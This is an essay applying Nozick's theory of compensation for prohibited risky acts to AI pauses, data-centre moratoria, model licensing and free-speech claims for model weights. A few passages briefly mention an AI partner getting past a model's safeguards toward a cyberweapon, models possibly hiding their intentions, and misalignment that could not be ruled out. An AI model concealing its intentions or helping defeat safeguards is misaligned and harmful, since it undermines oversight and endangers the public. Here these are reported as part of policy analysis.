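To separate these cases, Nozick first suggests a rule for acts that almost everyone does and that matter a great deal in people's lives (p. 81). Driving qualifies, while Russian roulette and the dangerous process don't. However, people can describe the same act in different ways. Russian roulette is a dangerous way of "having fun", and the process is a dangerous way of "earning a living", both of which nearly everyone does. A frontier developer could say that training a model is just a way of writing software, while the people it endangers could call it an experiment that might kill them. Both descriptions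 are true, so it is unclear whether the rule covers training.

Nozick therefore looks at the situation a ban leaves a person in. A ban makes someone worse off if he has less than he would otherwise have had, but it disadvantages him only if it leaves him hampered compared with the normal situation of others. A manufacturer who loses his most profitable process but can use a safer one is worse off, but not disadvantaged. If the process were his only way to earn a living, he would be disadvantaged, and Nozick thinks he should perhaps be compensated. He says the same about a man who can enjoy himself only by playing Russian roulette on others with a 100,000-chamber gun, an example he admits is extravagant.

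Somebody still has to decide what is normal, and Nozick concedes on page 82 that he has no theory of disadvantage. What counts as normal can also change. In 1900 hardly anyone drove, so a man who wasn't allowed to drive lived much as his neighbours did. Very few people train frontier models today, but many use AI at work. As using AI at work becomes more common, a ban on using it would disadvantage more people, even if a ban on training new models did not.

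### How much the epileptic driver gets

On page 111, Nozick explains how to calculate the payment:

compensation = cost of overcoming the disadvantage − costs the person would have had without the ban

Suppose taxis would cost the epileptic man $6,000 a year and running his own car would cost $4,500. The people who stop him from driving owe him the difference, $1,500 a year. He can add this to the $4,500 he no longer spends on a car and pay for the taxis.

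This works only if he would have spent the $4,500 in cash. Suppose he would have kept an old car going by repairing it himself, spending $1,000 on parts and fuel and many weekends of work that he values at $3,500. The formula still gives him $1,500, but with the $1,000 he saves on the car, he has only $2,500 for taxis. If he can't find the other $3,500 without hardship, Nozick would make the people who imposed the ban pay that too, for a total of $5,000 (pp. 111–112). But nobody has to compensate a person who can easily afford the substitute, so a millionaire with epilepsy would presumably have to pay for his own chauffeur.

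People may also compensate someone in kind if that is cheaper. A town could run a free bus past the man's house, and would then owe him money only for any remaining disadvantage.

### Why can't a developer name its price?

A film crew that wants to use a garden has to bargain with the owner, so it may seem that people who want a developer to stop should have to bargain with the developer. Nozick rejects this using the idea of a productive exchange (pp. 84–86). He treats an exchange as unproductive if both of the following are true:

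1. The buyer ends up no better off than if the seller had never had anything to do with him.
2. The seller threatens to act only because somebody might pay him not to.

Suppose your neighbour plans to put up an ugly building because he likes it. You would be better off if he didn't exist, but he has his own reason to build, so he may charge whatever you will pay him to stop. If he made the plan only so that you would pay him to drop it, he gives up nothing by dropping it and can't fairly charge you anything.

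An author who discovers a secret about you falls between a blackmailer and an ordinary seller. If including the secret in her book would raise her royalties from $40,000 to $50,000, she may charge you $10,000 to leave it out. She may not charge $100,000, even if you would pay that much.

If training a model is risky enough to justify a ban, Nozick requires that the developer be compensated only for the disadvantage of stopping. The developer can't bargain for a higher price, even if it really wants to train the model. Nozick would let a neighbour bargain over giving up an ugly building he likes, but he makes an exception when the buyer gets only a smaller chance that someone will cross his boundary.

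A good practical reason for this exception is that it stops developers from profiting by making their training runs more frightening. Suppose a run would earn a developer $500 million, and frightened people would pay $20 billion to prevent it. If the developer could bargain, it might get far more for cancelling the run than for completing it. This is a reason to refuse the developer the $20 billion, but it doesn't show that the developer should get less than the $500 million it loses, which is what full compensation would provide.

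Bargaining may still be useful when many small risks add up. On page 145, Nozick considers people who want to bring a total danger below some limit and need to stop only some of the contributors. They could pay enough contributors to stop, and the contributors would have some reason to compete on price. This suggests a way to choose among the eleven developers who each create a 0.1% risk. If the least profitable run is worth $200 million and the next is worth $250 million, the public could probably pay one developer between $200 million and $250 million to withdraw. Nobody would need a right to decide which developer must stop. A twelfth company might then announce a run just to get paid for cancelling it, but that would be an unproductive exchange, and the public could refuse to pay.

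### A one-year pause

Suppose that a government bans companies from training new frontier models for a year but lets them keep selling their existing ones, and that the danger is serious enough to justify the ban. The table uses invented figures to compare full compensation with what Nozick's principle requires.

| Person or company | Full compensation | Compensation for disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
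| A large developer that also sells advertising and cloud computing | $20 billion in lost profit | Nothing |
| A start-up whose only product was its next model | $200 million, its entire value | Nothing, unless its owners have no other way to earn a living |
| A researcher whose pay falls from $900,000 to $300,000 | $600,000 | Nothing |
| A technician who has to retrain | $29,000 | $9,000 |
| An investor whose shares fall in value | $50,000 | Usually nothing |
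| A patient waiting for a drug that AI might find | More than money can provide if she dies | Probably nothing |

The large developer is in the manufacturer's position. It loses a very profitable project, but it can still run its other businesses. Companies in other industries are allowed to pursue their best projects only because those projects happen to be safe.

The start-up may have to close, which seems much harsher. But a company has no life of its own to be hampered, so compensation depends on what happens to the people who own it and work there. Most founders of AI companies could find other work. A founder who had pledged her house to secure the company's loans would have a better claim, since losing her home might well disadvantage her. The public might then owe her enough to keep her housed, but not $200 million. It might also spend less by helping in kind, for example by giving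 the company free use of an existing model.

The researcher loses two thirds of her pay, but $300,000 still lets her live better than most people. The technician, who runs the machines used for training, earned $80,000. He takes a $12,000 course, finds another job at $60,000, and saves the $3,000 he would have spent travelling to his old one. He is $29,000 worse off over the year. If $60,000 is a normal wage, the lower pay isn't a disadvantage, but being unable to find work without the course would have been one. Under the formula, he is therefore owed $12,000 − $3,000 = $9,000.

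A caterer who sold lunches to the developer has lost a customer, as the old baker did, but he has no claim to compensation because the pause doesn't forbid him to do anything.

It is less clear whether investors are owed compensation. The ban restricts a company they partly own, but most of them would be in much the same position as anyone whose shares fell for another reason. But a retired man who had put all his savings into one developer might be unable to live normally. Nozick doesn't say whether a shareholder counts as someone the ban prohibits from acting.

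Patients have the most to lose. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If he is right about AI, even a short pause could lead to many deaths. But Nozick's principle covers people who are disadvantaged by being forbidden to do something, and a patient isn't forbidden to do anything when a company has to stop training a model. Similarly, if the epileptic man used to drive an elderly neighbour to hospital, the taxi money is owed to him rather than to her, although she may need it more.

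A patient might reply that the ban also takes away her freedom to buy what the company would have sold her. This complaint is strong if the drug exists and the government won't let her buy it, but weaker if nobody has discovered it, since she has no right to make anyone look for it. Anyone who finds this too harsh could still ask for help in kind, such as public money for ordinary drug research. Exempting AI models that design medicines would help more directly, but some of those models could also design a virus.

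The government could owe much more if it ordered the pause to find out whether a model was safe. Under Nozick's rule for mistaken delays, it would owe the large developer the full $20 billion if the model proved safe, and nothing if it proved dangerous. Officials who had to pay out of their own budget would have a strong reason to keep finding problems, so someone else should judge the results.

### Anthropic's voluntary delay

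*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei's announcement on 30 November that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei said that Anthropic wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, and that no safety incident had prompted the delay.

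Nobody forbade Anthropic to train the model, so nobody owes it compensation. Anthropic owes nothing to customers who wanted the model sooner, unless it had promised them a date. It also owes its shareholders nothing, because they have agreed to let managers make such decisions.

The delay also gives some evidence about the losses a pause might cause. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company was moving more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment. This suggests that many specialists could do other useful work during a pause, though finding it would be harder if every developer stopped at once and thousands of people competed for the same few jobs.

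Investors didn't seem alarmed by the delay. Anthropic had just raised $81 billion in the largest initial share sale on record (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Its shares, first sold at $83, rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading after the announcement (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*). But Amodei announced other plans the same day, and investors might react very differently to a delay that a government imposed.

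Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thought this was slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Amodei is measuring the company's position against its rivals, while Lifland is measuring the delay to dangerous AI, which can be much shorter than six weeks. A pause that covered every developer would set each of them back less in the race, because no rival could use the time to catch up.

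This difference matters because Nozick relies on the cost of compensation to prevent bad bans. He argues that if a ban is worth less to the people it protects than it costs the people it disadvantages, those it protects will be unable or unwilling to pay the compensation, and so won't impose the ban (p. 83). The people it protects therefore need to know how much safety it would provide.

Amodei has also proposed a law that would make developers wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These estimates are very uncertain and assume that the rule applies to every small improvement from January 2027. Developers could still sell their models during the wait, so the rule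 would probably disadvantage few people. It seems to achieve more delay, relative to the compensation it requires, than a six-week ban on starting pretraining would.

That comparison leaves out what people do with the time. Six weeks of work on security might prevent a disaster even if dangerous capabilities arrived only two days later. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because Amodei doesn't want authoritarian countries to build advanced AI first. Lifland disagrees and wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. Such a pause would probably disadvantage many more people than Anthropic's delay has, since it would stop the research that Anthropic is continuing.

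### The proposed halt to data-centre construction

In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed slowing AI by banning companies from building the data centres that run it. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders called this a "reasonable pause" in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. The first finding in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) is that experts and industry leaders have warned of catastrophic consequences from AI. The ban would last until Congress passed comprehensive AI legislation that expressly ended it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*.

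Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version in June, which also covers the expansion of existing centres (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, 2026, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). The idea has since gained support in both parties. Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) reported in November that leading House Democrats had called for a moratorium. The Republican senator Josh Hawley urged his colleagues to act, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026).

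Nozick would first ask whether the government may forbid building the data centres at all. The principle of compensation determines what is owed for a permissible ban, but paying compensation doesn't make every ban permissible. The case against limiting purchases of AI chips also applies to data centres, since both resemble the weapons in Nozick's arms build-up. The bill also covers more than frontier AI. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) defines a covered centre as one that has a peak power load above 20 megawatts and uses either high-performance server racks or liquid cooling, so a large centre built to forecast the weather could easily qualify.

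Suppose a company has spent $40 million on land and foundations for a weather-forecasting data centre, and can sell them for only $25 million after the government bans its construction. If the government had no right to stop the company, it should let the building continue and compensate the company for any loss the ban has caused. If it keeps the ban, it owes the company the full $15 million loss, whether or not the company is disadvantaged. An equally rich frontier developer that planned to use its data centre for a dangerous training run might get nothing, so the harmless builder has the better claim.

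Newsweek also reports complaints about noise, pollution and higher electricity bills. Noise and pollution can cross property boundaries, and Nozick would let the neighbours demand compensation from the data centre's owner. A household whose bill rises because a data centre buys a lot of electricity has a weaker claim, because it had no right to the old price, just as the old baker had no right to his customers.

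American law starts instead from the Fifth Amendment, which requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. If the government takes a field for a road, it normally pays the market value. If it only limits what an owner may do with the property, courts usually apply the Supreme Court's test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978) and consider how much value the owner lost, what the owner could reasonably have expected when investing, and what kind of rule it is. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Court held that the government must normally compensate an owner when a rule removes all economically valuable use of land, unless the owner never had a right to the forbidden use.

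Temporary bans are harder to challenge. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month halt to building near Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. An owner who could still use or sell a data-centre site for something else would probably struggle to win compensation, though the pause's lack of an end date might help.

Courts in these cases look mainly at the property, while Nozick looks at the person's situation. A billionaire who loses all use of a beach plot may get its market value from an American court, though he can live well without it. A man who loses his driving licence because of epilepsy normally gets nothing. If the danger justified both bans, Nozick would probably compensate the driver and not the billionaire.

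### Who pays, and what if they can't?

Nozick says that the people who impose a ban and benefit from it must pay compensation (p. 110). In his story, a protective agency can sell policies with or without protection from unreliable private punishment, and only clients who buy that protection have to compensate the independents (p. 114).

An AI pause protects everyone from a worldwide disaster or protects no one, so nobody can sell that protection to individuals. A dying woman who would rather accept the danger and hope AI leads to a cure gets the protection anyway. Making her pay for it would be much like making a man pay for books that someone threw into his house. Since Nozick rejects the principle of fairness, he can't easily justify taxing her, and the people who want the pause may have to pay for it themselves.

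The roughly 100 million American adults who say they are very concerned that AI could threaten human survival could probably afford Nozick's version of compensation. If the one-year pause disadvantaged 2,000 technicians by $9,000 each, the total would be $18 million, or 18 cents per concerned adult. If these adults also owed the large developer full compensation, they would have to pay about $200 each, and many would probably leave the payment to others.

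On page 146, Nozick considers a public that is too poor to pay compensation. He thinks that even a community of subsistence farmers may restrain a very dangerous person, but its members have to give until they are about as badly off as he is. Suppose ten families each harvest 100 sacks of grain, and a restriction reduces one family's harvest by 50 sacks. If the other nine give that family 5 sacks each, every family ends up with 95. When families start with different amounts, it is less clear what equal treatment means. Nozick mentions leaving everyone in the same position, reducing everyone's position by the same amount, or reducing it by the same percentage, but doesn't choose among them.

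A rich country couldn't use this exception to avoid paying a few thousand technicians. It might need the exception if it switched off existing AI models that millions of people depended on for their work. Even then, the government couldn't refuse to pay just because the bill was high, and taxpayers would have to share the hardship.

### "Either you have the right to forbid or you don't"

Anarchists objected to forbidding people to act and then compensating them. As Warren recounts, the first issue of the *Journal of Libertarian Studies*, in 1977, contained replies to Nozick by Murray Rothbard, Roy Childs and Randy Barnett. Barnett's view that compensation can't make aggression permissible applies to bans as well as injuries. On his view, if the epileptic man has a right to drive, paying him $1,500 doesn't entitle anyone to stop him.

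Nozick anticipated this objection. On page 83, he describes an opponent who says that if you have the right to forbid an act, you needn't compensate anyone, and if you don't, you should stop forbidding it. Nozick answers that you may have a right to forbid it "only provided you compensate" the people you stop.

A right can depend on payment, so the opponent's two options aren't the only ones. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), a crew kept their ship tied to another man's dock during a violent storm, and the ship damaged the dock. The Minnesota Supreme Court thought the crew had acted reasonably but still made the shipowner pay for the damage.

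But the shipowner had to pay for all the damage, whereas Nozick would often require people to pay for only part of the loss. He denies that this is merely a compromise between full compensation and none (p. 146), and he insists that a ban of this kind isn't an ordinary boundary crossing, which would require full compensation (p. 87).

This is the weakest part of Nozick's position. He asked why a harmless epileptic should bear the full burden of other people's inability to tell that he is harmless. A developer whose model would have been safe could ask the same about its $20 billion. Being rich makes the loss easier to bear, but doesn't explain why the developer should bear it. Nozick's best answer is that nobody should have to pay to be free from a serious danger they never accepted. That is persuasive when the danger is real, but less so when the people imposing the ban were mistaken.

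Eric Mack, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on Nozick, emphasizes the conflict between rights that let an owner refuse and rights that only guarantee payment. People restrained by a ban under Nozick's theory seem to have even less than the second kind, because they can't refuse the ban and many can't demand payment for their loss. In *Nozick on Unproductivity* (1981), Mack also argued that Nozick's idea of unproductive exchange has consequences Nozick didn't intend.

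Robert Paul Wolff's complaint that Nozick has only intuition to decide where to stop applies here too. Most people would agree that a man who can't get to work is disadvantaged, and that a company with billions in other profits isn't. The founder who may lose her house and the retired man who may lose his savings are much harder to classify. Without a theory of disadvantage, two sincere followers of Nozick could disagree about whether either is owed compensation.

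In *The Invisible Hand Strikes Back* (1977), Childs attacked the argument from another direction by imagining a new protective agency that copies the minimal state's own procedures. The state can't call those procedures too risky, so it has no right to forbid them. Once it stops forbidding them, it owes the new agency's customers no compensation and needn't protect them. Childs thought this would gradually turn the state back into one agency among many.

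An AI developer could make a similar argument during a pause. Suppose the government exempts its own laboratory because the laboratory takes strict precautions, and a private company then adopts the same ones. If the company's training run is no more dangerous than the government's, the government can't forbid it as too risky while continuing its own. Paying the company wouldn't solve this, because compensation is owed for a ban that the danger justifies, and the government has treated the same danger as acceptable.

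## Are AI licences an unjust prior restraint?

A government could require each developer to get a licence before training or releasing a powerful model, instead of pausing all AI development. This would be a prior restraint, because it would forbid training or release until an official approved it. Libertarians have several objections to licences, some of which also apply to a pause.

### The presumption of liberty

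Adam Thierer, a technology policy researcher now at the libertarian think tank R Street Institute, defended "permissionless innovation" in a 2014 book of that name. He argued that people should be free by default to try new technologies, and that governments should deal with problems as they arise. In his view, anyone who wants to stop an invention must first make a compelling case that it will seriously harm society.

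When campaigners called in 2023 for a six-month pause on training the largest AI models, Thierer and two co-authors answered that governments already had suitable tools, such as consumer protection laws and the power to recall defective products. *Freedom First*, by the American libertarian group The Advocates, similarly points out that fraud and discrimination are illegal whether or not someone uses AI to commit them.

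This approach works well for most software. If a recipe app recommends too much salt, people complain and the company corrects it. But people can learn from a mistake only if they survive it. Thierer's rule already makes an exception for serious harm, so he and the supporters of licences disagree partly about whether frontier AI falls under that exception. In 2026, a reader of Hanson's blog favoured regulating any product whose designers say it has a significant chance of conquering us. That proposal would restrict very few inventors, because almost no product fits the description.

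Unlike Thierer, Nozick would ask whether a model might cross anyone's boundaries. On his theory, even a compelling case that a model will put a million people out of work gives nobody a right to forbid it, because losing a job to a better product crosses no boundary. But if there were a good case that the model may kill a thousand people, that could justify stopping it, even if society as a whole would gain.

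### What officials don't know

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among millions of people and no central planner could collect it. Officials who license AI models face a similar problem. They can't foresee everything people would do with a model, so they can't weigh its benefits against its dangers.

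Officials may also understand the technology poorly. The legal scholar Nita Farahany describes a proposal by Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, to have companies report harm from AI as it happens, much as drug companies report side effects. Officials would then rely less on guesses about harms that may never occur. Such reporting is a good way to learn about common, minor harms, but it is less useful when the first serious accident could be a catastrophe, although reports of near misses might help.

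Hayek's argument is strongest against officials who try to decide whether a model would be good for society. It is weaker against officials who only want to know whether a model can break into a power company's computers, which they can test. A government that takes the argument seriously should therefore ask narrow questions. Developers don't fully understand their models either. METR found Anthropic's evidence far from adequate for ruling out misalignment, even though Anthropic had better access to its models than anyone else.

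### Who gains from a licence?

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. The Advocates expect this to happen with AI, because large companies can afford lawyers and lobbyists. They predict that the final rules will suit these companies and that small competitors won't be able to afford to comply. Ho has noted that restrictions on open weights might help companies that sell access to closed models.

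Suppose a licence costs $20 million in tests and legal work. That adds 1% to the cost of a $2 billion training run, but it triples the cost of a $10 million one. A licence required only for the largest runs would spare small developers, who couldn't afford such runs anyway. The argument from regulatory capture is therefore much stronger against a broad licence than a narrow one, though officials may be tempted to lower the size threshold later.

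Regulatory capture could also make people less safe. Officials who are friendly with a company may approve a dangerous model, and the company may then cite that approval in court as proof that it was careful. A libertarian could reasonably insist that a licence should never protect a developer from liability.

The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, worries about the opposite kind of capture. If a company can't earn anything from a model until the White House approves it, the White House can demand concessions. These may concern safety at first, but a later administration could demand changes to models' answers about politics.

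### The cost of waiting

Licensing delays safe models along with dangerous ones. If officials spend three months reviewing each of 100 models, and only one is dangerous, they delay 99 safe models to stop it. They also have a reason to be too slow, because the public will blame them for a disaster caused by a model they approved, but nobody can name the patients who would have lived if a medical model had arrived three months sooner.

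Nozick's theory offers little to those patients but a lot to the developers. Under his rule for mistaken delays, the government would owe full compensation to each developer whose model proved safe. At $50 million each, the bill for the 99 models would be $4.95 billion. Governments don't normally pay applicants for the time a review takes. If they had to, they would probably review models faster and exempt obviously harmless ones.

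### The power needed to enforce a pause

In 2023, the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that a pause would backfire. Safety researchers could test their ideas only on models no better than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. Chips would keep improving, so AI might advance suddenly once the pause ended. Development would also move to illegal laboratories and to countries that cared less about safety. She thought only very powerful global institutions could prevent this, and that they would create an unacceptable risk of permanent tyranny.

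Matthew Barnett developed the last point in the same online debate. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would restrict advanced AI for more than ten years, with no fixed end date. Germany's three-month nuclear moratorium in 2011 became part of a plan to abandon nuclear power altogether. An AI pause might last even longer, because nobody knows how to prove that a model isn't hiding its intentions.

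A long pause would also become harder to enforce each year. Belrose noted that the computing power a dollar buys had doubled about every two and a half years. Barnett cited an estimate that better methods halved the computation needed for a given result in image recognition every nine months. If both trends continued for five years, the cost of training a given model would fall by a factor of

2^(5/2.5) × 2^(5/0.75) ≈ 4 × 102 ≈ 400

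A training run that costs $1 billion today would then cost about $2.5 million, which thousands of ordinary businesses could afford. Progress might slow during a pause, but Barnett thought better methods came mostly from small experiments, which only an intrusive police force could stop.

This is a serious argument against a worldwide pause lasting decades, but a much weaker one against licensing today's largest training runs, which few companies can afford. Part of Belrose's case is also out of date, because during a pause that began now, researchers would be working with far more capable models than GPT-4. Barnett conceded that an AI catastrophe would be worse than a global police state, and said only that the evidence in 2023 was too weak to justify such a state. In 2025 he co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate jobs with AI, so he now has a financial interest in continued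 AI progress.

Robin Hanson still opposed a pause in 2026, and noted that the number of countries and companies able to afford powerful AI was rising fast. When a reader objected that governments had controlled nuclear weapons without a world government, Hanson replied that far fewer people had ever been able to make those. Hanson also thought that AI was unlikely to kill all humans soon, and that a successful AI civilization would be very valuable even without humans. A follower of Nozick could use the claim about likelihood but not the claim about value, because a civilization of machines, however valuable it might be, gives nobody a right to endanger people who are alive now.

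### Is computer code speech?

American opponents of licensing can also appeal to the First Amendment, because courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints on speech. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1979 a judge did stop a magazine from printing an article about the design of the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. If publishing an AI model is speech, a law that requires approval first will be very hard to defend.

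The leading cases concern ordinary computer code. Programmers write source code in a language people can read, and a computer translates it into object code, which is meant for machines.

| Case | What someone wanted to publish | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999) | Source code for encryption | The court held that the code was expressive and that the government couldn't require a licence to publish it, but later withdrew its opinion |
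| *Junger v. Daley* (2000) | Encryption source code on a professor's website | The First Amendment protects source code, but some restrictions may still be lawful |
| *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) | A program that unlocks DVDs | The code was speech, but the ban was lawful because it targeted what the program did |
| *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026) | Files for making guns with a 3D printer | The company hadn't shown that its files expressed anything |

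In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Judge Krause (2026) held for a federal appeals court that the First Amendment can cover code, but not purely functional code. She rejected "code is speech", which is how people often summarize the first three cases. Under her opinion, courts must consider what kind of code it is, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for and what it expresses. She borrowed an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, that robbing a bank is an excellent way to teach someone how to rob a bank, yet nobody has a First Amendment right to do it.

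The court refused to rehear the case in April (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won’t revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). In August, Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers code that communicates something, without any further sign that the code is expressive. In September, the Supreme Court told New Jersey to respond (Edwards, 2026, *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*).

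### Are model weights speech?

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that weights are much less like speech than source code is. A programmer can read source code and see how an idea works, but even an expert learns almost nothing by looking at the billions of numbers that make up a large model's weights. People share weights mainly so that computers can run the model.

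He allows for exceptions. Someone might publish weights as a protest against regulation, and a rule that stopped people from using a model at all might violate their rights. But most people use models that run on a company's own computers, so they don't need the weights.

A model's answers look more like speech than its weights do. Barthold (2026), writing for the advocacy group TechFreedom in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, argues that Americans have a right to receive ideas from any source, and that a company makes editorial choices when it selects training data and sets a model's limits. Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, argues that laws aimed at these models should have to pass the courts' toughest test. *LLMs and SCOTUS*, on the economist Bryan Caplan's blog, concludes that nearly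 all AI regulation is illegal. One reader objected that an AI agent, which acts for its user, is more like a human employee than a piece of writing.

Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* replies that a chatbot's answer often expresses something neither its user nor its developer thinks. It compares AI models to tools for making speech, which get weaker protection than speech itself. A drought-prone state may ban outdoor fires even if protesters then can't burn effigies. By the same reasoning, a state could forbid the release of a model that helps people make biological weapons, as long as the rule targeted the danger and not opinions. A ban on models that criticize the government would be unconstitutional.

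Courts haven't settled whether AI outputs and model weights are speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a teenager who killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot, a federal judge declined, at an early stage of the case, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) also considers the status of weights unclear, but recommends building speech protections into any licensing system regardless.

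The constitutional question matters less to many libertarians than it may seem. Rothbard thought there was no separate right to free speech, only a right to use one's own property, such as a printing press. He would therefore defend a developer's right to use its own computers whether or not weights are speech. Nozick would ask whether publishing the weights crosses someone's boundary, or makes a crossing likely enough to justify prohibiting publication.

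### Right-to-compute laws

Some American states have turned the argument from property into law. Montana was the first, with its Right to Compute Act of April 2025, which limits government restrictions on owning or using computers for lawful purposes. A restriction must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest, which the act defines as an interest of the highest order that officials can't achieve by less restrictive means. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts model bills for conservative state legislators, has since offered other states a similar bill.

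This resembles strict scrutiny, the test courts apply to laws that restrict speech because of its content. A Montana law that required a licence for every large data centre would probably fail, because most data centres endanger nobody. A law that made developers show that a model couldn't help people build a biological weapon would have a better chance, since preventing mass death is clearly a compelling interest. The state would still have to explain why a milder rule wouldn't work.

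Because the act covers only "lawful purposes", legislators could make it a crime to train a certain kind of model and then argue that the act didn't apply. A court would probably reject this argument, since accepting it would make the act nearly worthless. The act also doesn't restrict the federal government, so it wouldn't have helped the developers whose models Washington held back in 2026.

Nozick's theory would require compensation for people disadvantaged by a justified restriction, which Montana's act doesn't do. But unlike Montana's act, it wouldn't require a government to prove that a restriction on a very dangerous activity was the mildest one possible.

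### Washington's licensing system in 2026

On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* explains that the order told national security agencies to create a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The agencies would then design a system for developers to voluntarily submit unreleased models. The government would get access up to 30 days before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft.

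NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* notes that Trump's executive order expressly doesn't authorize "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". According to the legal publication Just Security, the president couldn't have created a compulsory system without authority from an existing or new law. But a critic quoted in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* predicted that the order would prepare the way for licensing, and objected to keeping the details secret from the public and most of the developers' staff.

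Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreigners, including its own foreign employees, from using its two newest models, Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, reports that Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours. Rozenshtein thinks the department probably relied on export-control law, which lets it impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter. It had never before used that law to control access to an AI model. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog called the export rules a "strained fit".

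The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, said a trusted partner had got past Fable's safeguards in a way that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the partner had found only a few minor weaknesses, which the government already knew about and people could also find with other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

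Access resumed on July 1. By then the government had also intervened at OpenAI. On June 26, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI confirmed that it would first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of government-vetted organizations. OpenAI added that this arrangement shouldn't become the "long-term default". In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, Lee (2026) took the intervention as evidence that the government wasn't singling out Anthropic.

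Thierer said in R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026) that the administration's priority had apparently become "first and foremost taking down Anthropic", which had been fighting the Pentagon in court. Critics with quite different politics also saw a licensing system. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called it involuntary, and the left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* called it voluntary "in name only". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called it the worst kind of licensing, because officials acted arbitrarily and only after a model's release.

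The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but didn't publish it. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the framework covered, who was allowed to see it, and whether developers could share covered models with foreign governments.

Nozick's theory supports several of the critics' complaints. A developer tested in secret under secret rules can't check that the method is reliable and fair, as Nozick's procedural right requires. If Anthropic was right that GPT-5.5 had the same weaknesses, the government also accepted a risk from one company that it wouldn't tolerate from another. And if the danger was as slight as Anthropic said, Nozick would have the government pay for the 19 days of lost sales.

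However, the theory doesn't condemn the intervention outright. If Sacks was right, a company knowingly kept selling something that could help people attack strangers' computers. That resembles publishing the bank-alarm plans, a case Nozick left open. But an order against foreigners would be a strange remedy, because an American criminal is just as dangerous to his victims.

### Which licences could Nozick allow?

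A rule that punished developers merely for lacking a licence would resemble one Nozick rejects, under which the dominant agency punishes people merely for using a method it hasn't approved. On page 103, he suggests that the agency may instead publish a list of methods it considers reliable and fair. Nobody needs permission to use a different method, but Nozick says it would take a "brave soul" to do so, since the agency will punish anyone whose method it finds unreliable.

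A government could treat AI safety in the same way. It might publish a list of tests and precautions it considers adequate for each kind of danger. A developer that followed the list could go ahead, and one with a better method could use that instead, at its own risk. Officials couldn't block a project by delaying a decision on an application. A developer would commit an offence if it endangered people without adequate grounds, but not merely by lacking a certificate.

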